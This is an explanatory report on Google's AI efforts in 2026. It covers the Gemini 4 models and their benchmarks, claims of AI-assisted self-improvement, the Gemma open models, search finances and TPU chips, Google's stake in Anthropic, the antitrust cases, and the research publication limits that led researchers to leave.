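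Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the neglect of coding, which one of them traced to the summer of 2025, when rivals were building coding agents (programs that write, run and correct software with little help). The same technology soon proved useful for office work, such as organising files and drafting documents, so a weakness in coding became a weakness in general products. The same engineer said that by the time a company notices such a gap, months have passed and the matter has become political.

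A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in coding and agents, which makes the engineers' account more credible. But Google was already working on coding, and launched Antigravity, a platform for coding agents, on the same day as Gemini 3. The disputes Reuters reported among Gemini's project leaders may also have mattered.

Google may also have concluded that 3.5 Pro was too small. In July, Pichai said that the next frontier would need "much larger base models" and that Google was putting a lot of its computing power into Gemini 4 (9to5Google, 2026). A base model is the network before developers train it further for particular uses. If Google was already training a larger base model, it had less reason to use scarce chips to repair 3.5 Pro, which would soon have been out of date. This would explain why Google shelved the model, but not why it was late.

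### The autumn recovery

Google announced Argon on 30 September and Carbon four weeks later. It gave both first to selected cybersecurity companies, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Each reached the public about two weeks later. Neon went on sale the day it was announced, 18 November, and replaced both Argon and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

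Kavukcuoglu claimed at the end of November that this progress had put Google back in the race. The best independent check is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of skills such as coding, carrying out long tasks and recalling facts correctly. Carbon came first with 59 when Google announced it on 28 October, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

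Few people could use Carbon while it led. Google opened it to paying developers and its top-tier subscribers on 10 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier the same day, as Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* noted. By 18 November, Neon was third with 61, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra.

These differences are small. Carbon and Opus 5.5 each gained a point on the index between late October and mid-November, so a one-point lead means little. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model* warned that benchmarks give only a partial picture when the best models score so closely.

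Google's recovery is clearest in coding, the weakness its engineers had complained about. In August, Hill-Smith said Google's models lagged significantly on tests of coding agents. Three months later, Neon matched Anthropic's best models on his company's Coding Agent Index, at about half the cost or less.

| Model | Coding Agent Index | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 59 | $6.86 |
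| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 58 | $15.47 |

The index tests each model with its own company's coding tool, so Neon's result partly reflects Google's tool, Antigravity. In Google's own comparison, Opus 5.5 beat Neon on two coding benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0, according to Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*. The evidence suggests that Google has caught up in coding, but not that it leads.

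Artificial Analysis is independent of Google, but the two do work together. In November it helped Google DeepMind launch a benchmark for office work with complex documents. Neon came close to the top, but Google DeepMind was involved in the benchmark, so that result deserves less weight than the main index. Copes provides another outside result: Neon came second on SimpleBench, a test of common sense built around trick questions.

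Some of Google's price claims also need qualifying. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at xhigh cost 17% less per task than Carbon ($6.44 against $7.76), but that comparison used Carbon's standard price. Google was selling Carbon at half that price until 30 November, which would cut its cost per task to about $3.88. Neon also used about 15% more output tokens than Carbon at that setting, so its saving came entirely from a lower price per token, which Google can change at any time.

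Kavukcuoglu also told the Financial Times that Neon had brought record daily use of Antigravity and the Gemini app, but he gave no user numbers or market share, according to Mint. A growing app will often set a record when it gets a popular new model, so this is weak evidence that Google is taking customers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Does Gemini help to build Gemini?

Kavukcuoglu gave part of the credit for Google's progress to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors. The clearest published example is older. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. It works in a loop:

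1. Gemini reads a program and suggests changes to it.
2. Automatic tests run each changed version and score it, for example on speed.
3. The system stores the best versions and shows some of them to Gemini as the starting point for new suggestions.

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which takes up much of the time in training a neural network. The system found a way to make one important part of this calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving is far too small to account for the recovery of 2026.

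Google has since given examples of agents doing larger engineering jobs. Argon agents found ways to use memory better across Google's data centres and freed more than 300 tebibytes, according to Help Net Security. They are also rewriting old code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, though more than 800,000 lines for one operating system were still in testing and review in October. This work saves computing power and engineers' time, but it is still some way from AI coming up with the ideas for the next model.

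Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reported that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop future Gemini models. That would be a more important step, because choosing which experiments to run is a large part of research. But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) pointed out that the interview in which Kavukcuoglu made his claim did not give the size of the effect or describe the training process. It added that the claim did not mean Gemini could develop its successor by itself.

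The progress has other good explanations. Google trained a larger base model, gave it more chips and put more effort into coding after the failure of 3.5 Pro. The pace of release is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Argon, Carbon and Neon may share much of their early training, in which case four models in seven weeks did not require four full training runs. Kavukcuoglu had a commercial reason to emphasise self-improvement, since investors like to hear that progress will speed up. Better coding models probably do help Google's researchers work faster, though only Google can measure by how much. Neglecting coding in 2025 therefore probably slowed Google's research as well as its sales.

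### The open models

Customers can use Gemini only through Google or its partners, but Google has also released models whose weights anyone can download. It began doing so well before the merger.

| Model | Date | Sizes (parameters) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 110 million and 340 million | Apache 2.0 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 60 million to 11 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma | February 2024 | 2 billion and 7 billion | Google's own terms |
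| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | 9 billion and 27 billion, with 2 billion added in July | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | Google's own terms |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | About 2 billion to 31 billion | Apache 2.0 |

Google trained BERT by hiding about 15% of the words in a text and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. This made BERT good at interpreting sentences, and Google used it in Search, but it was not designed to write. T5 could interpret and write text because Google turned every task into one with text as both input and output. The input might be an English sentence with an instruction to translate it into German, or an article with an instruction to summarise it. Google's researchers also published T5's training data, a cleaned collection of web pages containing about 750 gigabytes of text.

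Google kept the weights of its largest language models, LaMDA, PaLM and Gemini, to itself. Meta's Llama models, which developers could download from 2023, showed strong demand for open models, and Google returned to releasing them with Gemma in 2024. The first three versions of Gemma came with terms that banned certain uses and let Google restrict anyone who broke them, which many companies' lawyers dislike. Gemma 4 has the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software with very few conditions. Hugging Face's *Welcome Gemma 4* (2026) praised the change and the model's quality, though Hugging Face hosts open models and had worked with Google on the release.

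Developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants by the launch of Gemma 4, according to Google's *Gemma 4*. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so there are far fewer users than downloads. The variants are better evidence of interest because somebody had to make each one.

Google says it releases Gemma for free to help developers push the boundaries of AI, but it also has commercial reasons. People who build on Gemma get used to Google's tools and may later pay for Gemini, and a free model from Google takes attention away from Meta's and Chinese models. Google gives up little, since the largest Gemma is small enough to run on a single powerful computer and does not compete with the best Gemini models. Outside researchers can also study the inside of a Gemma model, which they cannot do with Gemini. The main drawback is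 that Google cannot withdraw the weights after people have downloaded them, so if a Gemma model turned out to be dangerous, a safety fix would reach only those who chose to install it.

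## How do search profits, custom chips and a stake in Anthropic support Google's AI?

Google can train Gemini, and give Gemma away, because search advertising earns far more than it costs to run. Google also saves money by designing its own AI chips, although outsiders cannot tell how much. It owns about 14% of its rival Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google. A US court has ruled that Google protected its search business illegally, but the court's orders have so far left all three sources of support in place.

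### Search profits and capital spending

Capital spending is money spent on things that last for years, which at Alphabet are mostly servers and data centres. These serve Google's products and cloud customers as well as its researchers. The figures in the table come from Alphabet's annual reports and, for 2026, from its latest plan.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Search revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) |
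|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 182.5 | 104.1 | 41.2 | 22.3 |
| 2021 | 257.6 | 149.0 | 78.7 | 24.6 |
| 2022 | 282.8 | 162.5 | 74.8 | 31.5 |
| 2023 | 307.4 | 175.0 | 84.3 | 32.3 |
| 2024 | 350.0 | 198.1 | 112.4 | 52.5 |
| 2025 | 402.8 | 224.5 | 129.0 | 91.4 |
| 2026 (plan) | | | | 195 to 205 |

Alphabet's operating profit grew by about half between 2023 and 2025, while its capital spending nearly tripled. Under the 2026 plan, capital spending would double. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent as much on capital projects in less than two weeks as DeepMind had cost from 2015 to 2022.

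Alphabet does not publish a profit for search alone. The nearest figure is for Google Services, the segment that also includes YouTube and Android. Its profit was about $139 billion in 2025, more than Alphabet's total, because the segment's figure excludes the losses of Other Bets and the cost of Alphabet's central AI research. Search brought in about two-thirds of the segment's revenue.

Alphabet is becoming less dependent on search. Search supplied 56% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2024, according to Axios' *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products* (2024), and 50% two years later, based on figures in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $30.7 billion, double that of a year earlier, and its operating profit of $11.1 billion was 27% of the group's. Growth in search revenue slowed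 from 17% in the second quarter of 2026, as reported by PPC Land (2026), to 12% in the third. One reason, according to Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, is that Google earns less from a query in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, than from an ordinary one, as reported in Clubic's *Google avoue gagner moins d’argent avec l’IA*.

Operating profit is a poor guide to how much cash Alphabet has left, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its expected life, which Alphabet puts at six years. If it spends $30 billion on servers, its profit falls by only about $5 billion a year, even though it pays the full amount up front. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, a shortfall of $9.1 billion. A $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine accounted for more than half of the gap. But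 Alphabet had also had a shortfall in the previous quarter, and it had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of the year to meet its plan, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares that quarter. It still had $265.1 billion in cash and securities, so it was not short of money. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* reported that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects capital spending to rise "significantly" in 2027. Rijo found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, some of them running beyond 2031.

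Alphabet's shares fell by about 10% in after-hours trading when it published these results. Page and Brin can outvote unhappy shareholders, but selling new shares and bonds gives Alphabet more reason to care what investors think. For years search profits more than covered the cost of DeepMind's research, but AI now costs so much that Google's managers need Gemini to pay for itself.

### Why Google designs its own chips

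Google began work on the TPU, a chip for running neural networks, after a 2013 estimate of the computing power that voice search would need. If people used it for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognised their speech would have required Google to double its computing capacity. Google installed the chip in data centres in 2015.

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A layer's weights form one matrix, and the inputs for several examples form another, so a single matrix multiplication does the multiplying and adding for every unit and every example. Attention in a transformer is also mostly matrix multiplication.

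The arithmetic is simple, but an ordinary processor wastes energy repeatedly fetching numbers from memory and storing results. Reading a number from a separate memory chip can take more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. The TPU avoids most of these memory accesses with a systolic array, a grid of small calculators that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The name comes from systole, the contraction of the heart, because data moves through the grid in regular beats.

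Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units, and the chip has to process two examples. The inputs are (5, 6) for one example and (7, 8) for the other. The first unit has weights 1 and 3, and the second has weights 2 and 4:

(5 6; 7 8) × (1 2; 3 4) = (23 34; 31 46)

Here a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The chip loads one weight into each of four cells, and the weights stay there. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right on each beat, and running totals move down. The lower row starts one beat later, so each input arrives with the total it belongs to.

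| Beat | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 3 + 5 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 8 × 3 + 7 = **31** | 6 × 4 + 10 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 8 × 4 + 14 = **46** |

The four answers come out at the bottom, and the chip has read each input from memory once and used it twice. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so it could use each input 256 times after reading it once. At 700 million clock cycles a second, its 65,536 cells could do about 46 trillion multiplications a second.

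Norman Jouppi, who led the design, and his colleagues reported in 2017 that the chip ran Google's neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and graphics chips (GPUs) of its time. Google did the testing, and newer GPUs were already on sale by the time the results were published. The chip's fixed grid sits partly idle when a matrix is the wrong size or the task involves other kinds of calculation. Nvidia's GPUs, which most other AI laboratories use, can do more kinds of work.

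Google has since added chips for training and linked more of them into pods, groups with fast direct connections that work as one machine.

| Year | Chip | Main change | Chips in the largest pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | TPU v1 | Could run trained networks but not train them | |
| 2017 | TPU v2 | Could also train networks | 256 |
| 2018 | TPU v3 | Liquid cooling and more than twice the speed | 1,024 |
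| 2020 | TPU v4 | Optical switches that can route around broken machines | 4,096 |
| 2023 | TPU v5p | Much faster, with more memory | 8,960 |
| 2024 | Trillium | More speed for its power, in small pods | 256 |
| 2025 | Ironwood | Designed mainly for running models | 9,216 |
| 2026 | TPU 8t and 8i | Separate chips for training (8t) and running models (8i) | 9,600 (8t) |

The speeds Google advertises for its custom chips are hard to compare across generations, partly because it reports newer chips' speeds for calculations with shorter, less precise numbers, which are quicker to multiply.

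### What owning the chips saves

Google's custom chips, called TPUs, save money mainly by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia has recently kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products, so a customer pays about $4 for something that cost $1 to make. Google still pays some profit to Broadcom, an American chip company that helps design TPUs, and to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them.

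Suppose, with made-up costs, that a chip costs $10,000 to make. At Nvidia's margin, Google would pay $40,000 for it. If Google's TPU suppliers together kept half of what it paid them, a TPU with the same production cost would cost Google $20,000. Google must also pay its own chip designers, which would add $2,000 a chip if they cost $2 billion a year and Google built a million chips a year. Google would then save $18,000 a chip, but the saving would shrink quickly if it built fewer chips or if a TPU did less work than the Nvidia chip it replaced.

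Google does not publish what a TPU costs, how many it has built, or how it divides them between Gemini, its other products and cloud customers, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the chips help its AI work. Google is also still exposed to shortages, because it competes with Nvidia for TSMC's manufacturing capacity and for memory chips.

Customer demand is some evidence that TPUs are good value, but less than it seems. Anthropic uses them alongside chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic also says its customers want more computing than it can supply. A company short of computing will buy almost any suitable chip, even if it is not the cheapest.

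Google has also taken on risk to sell TPUs. By July 2026 it had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). These guarantees reassure the data centres' owners and lenders that Google will pay the rent if a tenant cannot. They cost Google nothing while the tenants can pay, but could cost it a great deal if demand for AI computing fell and several tenants failed together.

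### The stake in Anthropic

Google put $300 million into Anthropic in 2023, according to News Ghana's *Google Commits Up to US$40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), and has invested several times since.

| Date | Google's investment |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $300 million, then $2 billion |
| 2025 | $1 billion, then a planned $750 million in September |
| 24 April 2026 | $10 billion in cash, and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets |
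| November 2026 | $10 billion of shares when Anthropic joined the stock market, counted towards the $30 billion |

The April investment valued Anthropic at $350 billion, according to ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*. Google could tie the $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), which examined contracts that Anthropic later made public with the targets blacked out. The November purchase reduced the amount Google could later lend, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

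Google made much of the investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price. The notes held by Google and Amazon convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). New investors paid $83 a share on 19 November, so $1 million in notes that convert at $2.09 would have become shares worth nearly $40 million.

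After Anthropic's initial public offering, Google owned 13.7% of the company, or roughly 1.77 billion shares, worth about $147 billion at the offer price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, making the stake worth about $172 billion. The investments in the table total about $24 billion. Google would have to sell shares to spend any of the gain on chips.

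Google's shares in Anthropic give it almost no formal power. They are Class N shares, which have no votes and turn into voting shares only when Google sells them to an unrelated buyer. Data Center Dynamics reported that, according to court filings from 2025, Google also had no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer. A contract caps Google's stake at just under 15%.

Google does not control Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and generally choose most of its board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. The trustees therefore have roughly the power that DeepMind's founders wanted for independent directors. Google refused DeepMind this arrangement but accepted it when investing in Anthropic, a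 rival. It gave up less in Anthropic's case because it had never controlled the company.

### How the money comes back

Anthropic has contracted to buy at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Google receives the money only as it delivers the computing. The figure was $114.5 billion, payable through 2033, in the filing a week earlier. Anthropic expects to pay Google and other suppliers another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google also earns a fee when its cloud customers buy access to Claude.

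Critics call such deals circular. Suppose Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic, which spends it all on Google's computing. Google Cloud reports $10 billion of revenue, but Google has only got back the cash it invested. In effect, Google has paid for Anthropic shares with chips and electricity. The shares may be a good purchase, but their value depends on what Anthropic does after Google has reported the revenue.

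Most of the contract cannot be circular, because even the full $40 billion would cover only a third of the $121.3 billion. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The larger worry is that this revenue cannot support its purchase commitments and leases, which came to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year.

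Some suppliers are also lending Anthropic the money to pay them. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for the rent on chips, according to Rijo. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt. If Anthropic's sales fell short of expectations, Google could lose a large customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time.

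### A hedge, a customer or a way to influence a rival?

Google's stake in Anthropic is too small to be a good hedge against Claude beating Gemini. Google owns less than 14% of Anthropic, and at the closing price on the first day of trading the stake was worth about 5% of Alphabet's market value. If chatbots made by Anthropic and others took a large part of the search business, the gain on the shares would make up for only a little of the loss.

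Winning a customer is a better explanation for the investment. Anthropic's orders let Google spread the cost of designing TPUs over many more chips and give other buyers a reason to take them seriously. DT Next's *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic* also stressed that the investments had secured demand for Google's cloud business. But Google can't use the TPUs that serve Anthropic for Gemini, and it was short of computing power for its own models in the same year. It also helped finance and equip a company that was beating it in coding. If Google had refused to supply Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia would probably have sold it more chips, so refusing would have hurt Google Cloud more than Claude.

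Influence is harder to rule out, because a supplier can have power over a company without voting rights. In its filing, Anthropic described the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warned that they could see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. The three companies brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Google could also slow deliveries or refuse to expand them, within the limits of its contracts. No public evidence shows that Google has done any of this, and Anthropic has reduced the risk by using several suppliers. The evidence fits a sale of chips much better than an attempt to control a competitor.

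Competition authorities have examined Google's partnership with Anthropic without ordering changes. In November 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, so the deal did not qualify for a merger investigation. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including this one. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about rivals. Both reviews came before Google's 2026 commitment and the largest chip contracts, so they are of little use in judging how much Anthropic depends on Google now.

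### The US search case

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over search in 2020. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google handled about 90% of American searches. It paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to Apple, phone makers and others, largely to be the default search engine, which most people do not change. Rivals therefore received fewer searches, leaving them less data to improve their results and less money to bid for default placement.

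Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025 and completed the order later that year. The enforcers had asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search and investors were pouring money into them. He did three main things instead:

- He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, so that Google cannot use the same method to shut out other chatbots.
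- He let Google keep paying for default placement, as long as the deals are not exclusive and last no more than a year.
- He ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, who can include makers of chatbots, and to supply them with search results.

In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped the idea in March 2025, saying that a forced sale might have unintended consequences for the field.

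Mehta's order helps rivals mainly by making Google share data, because Google can still outbid them for placement. But by the end of October 2026, Google had not yet had to hand anything over. Mehta said at a hearing that he was concerned about the slow preparations (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). Google told the court that the enforcers were demanding measures that went beyond the order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

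Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won its position with the better product, and that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the ruling but stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Without a ban, the states argued, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026).

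The court will hear the arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*), so Mehta's ruling and remedies still stood in December 2026. A ban on payments might not hurt Google at first, because Google would save billions of dollars a year and many people would choose it anyway. But a rival such as OpenAI would find it easier to win a place on phones.

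### European measures on AI search

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet paid a fine that the European Commission had imposed on Google in 2018 for making phone makers install its search app. Google had kept the money for eight years while it appealed, and the payment equalled a tenth of its capital spending that quarter.

More recent European measures deal with AI directly. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' pages and YouTube videos for its AI without paying fairly or letting the owners refuse. A website could tell Google not to train Gemini on its pages. But to keep them out of the AI summaries in search, it also had to restrict how they appeared in ordinary results, which many publishers depend on for readers.

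In October 2025 Britain's competition regulator gave Google a special status in search that lets the regulator set rules for the company. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app. In January 2026 the regulator proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI summaries. The same month the European Commission began to specify what Google must do under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. It is considering which search data Google has to share, whether chatbot makers may have it, and how to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones that Gemini has.

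## Why did Google publish less research, and why did so many researchers leave?

For more than a decade, Google attracted researchers partly by letting them publish most of their work. It began holding papers back in 2023, and many of its best-known researchers have since left. Some left because of the limits on publishing, but probably more of them left for money or the chance to run their own companies.

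### Why the laboratories used to publish

University researchers build their careers on papers. In AI, the most important papers appear at annual conferences such as NeurIPS, where other researchers review the submissions and reject most of them. A former DeepMind researcher said in a 2023 interview with Tegus, a research service for investors, that DeepMind had mostly hired elite academics who were building their careers this way. Publishing helped both laboratories recruit such people, and outsiders tested and improved the published methods for free, but competitors could also use those methods.

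In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures in Sifted, and only Meta and Google had more influence. Hassabis made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective, three people told Reuters (carried in The Indian Express as *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*), and he could win one only with published work.

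Google had some limits on publishing research before 2023. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". After the dispute with Timnit Gebru, managers promised staff a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and said that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

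### The rules of 2023 and 2025

In early 2023 Google told its researchers to publish findings only after it had had a chance to use them in products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, citing The Washington Post, attributed the change partly to concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Jeff Dean introduced the rule, according to Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*. A rule like this could have kept the transformer secret for about two years, the time Google took to put one into its search engine.

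OpenAI was also becoming more secretive. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, said it had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because AGI would be too powerful to give away. If Google had kept publishing everything, it would have helped a competitor that was sharing less in return.

The Financial Times interviewed seven current and former scientists and reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its publication rules stricter, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that the laboratory considered strategically sensitive had to wait six months. Researchers also needed several approvals to publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

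ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that Google DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including some with sensitive information about Gemini. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the laboratory had also held back papers that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

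Delaying a paper on how to train a better model protects Google's business, and people who worry about the spread of powerful AI might welcome the delay. Blocking a paper on Gemini's weaknesses is harder to defend, because it protects Google's reputation at the expense of people who rely on the model. The evidence that Google blocked papers comes from unnamed researchers, some of whom had left. But Google DeepMind did not deny the embargo. It said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research.

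The best on-the-record evidence comes from Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack AI systems and joined Google Brain in 2018. His *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), published a month before the Financial Times report, explained why he was leaving for Anthropic. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing his work through regardless of the rules. He blamed the laboratory's leadership but praised his direct managers. He believed research on security flaws should be open by default, because no single organisation can find and fix them all.

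A current researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the laboratory publishing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google has not announced looser publication rules since.

### How much less does Google publish?

Nobody outside Google can measure how many papers the rules have stopped. Google still publishes a lot. Google Research's *Google at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) reports over 175 accepted papers, but one year's total cannot show a trend or whether the most valuable results are missing.

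Two studies have looked at the whole industry. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of experimental papers with at least one company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021, then declined notably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of company-funded papers at leading conferences fell after 2020. According to the paper, this does not necessarily mean companies do less AI research.

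These figures cover many companies besides Google, and the declines began before Google's 2023 rule. A share can also fall because universities publish more. The evidence that Google has become more secretive therefore comes mainly from what its researchers say.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is an example of the new approach, which outsiders partly reversed in this case. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs described the system in *Nature* in May 2024. Unlike AlphaFold 2, it predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs.

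DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2's code, but for AlphaFold 3 it gave scientists only a website where they could request predictions for non-commercial work. The paper came with pseudocode, which describes a program's steps but cannot be run on a computer. The website also limited which other molecules scientists could add to a protein, so they could not predict how it would behave with a potential new drug, which was the ability Isomorphic needed for its business. DeepMind said that the website struck the right balance between access and commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*.

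Ten scientists protested in a letter to *Nature* that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and that the paper disclosed about as much as would suit an announcement on a company website. More than 1,000 people had signed by 28 May, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. *Nature* replied that it weighs many factors when authors withhold code, including the biosecurity risk that someone might use the software to make something harmful (Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024)). DeepMind's own explanation had been largely commercial, though biosecurity is a reasonable concern with a tool of this kind.

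Within days Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science research, promised on social media to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months. ASBMB's writer doubted the promise because a post does not bind the company, but Google DeepMind kept it, releasing the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use only. Scientists who wanted the trained weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), written for users of a molecular modelling program.

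The protest worked partly because DeepMind wanted the credit that comes with a paper in *Nature*. Scientists cannot put the same pressure on Google over Gemini, because Google publishes Gemini's technical reports itself. Isomorphic kept the commercial rights to AlphaFold 3, though independent groups have since built their own versions.

Over the year to July 2026, Google DeepMind disbanded the AlphaFold team and moved most of the original authors to projects such as Gemini, enzyme design and nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic. Kohli said that the laboratory had organised its science around "grand challenges" for nine years and that "the strategy has evolved", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. The laboratory now also builds Gemini systems to help scientists in many fields.

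Some outside biologists thought breaking up the AlphaFold team was sensible. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Debora Marks of Harvard asked why anyone would carry on after finishing the job. But the same article reported that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige and little revenue. His successors may find it harder to make a similar decision.

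### Where the researchers went

All eight authors of the transformer paper left Google, and seven of them founded companies.

| Researcher | Where they went | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Near, 2017 | Blockchain software |
| Aidan Gomez | Cohere, 2019 | Language models for businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | OpenAI, 2021 | Joined as a researcher |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Inceptive, 2021 | Designs medicines from RNA |
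| Noam Shazeer | Character, 2021 | Chatbots that play characters |
| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | Adept, 2022, then Essential AI | AI agents, then language models |
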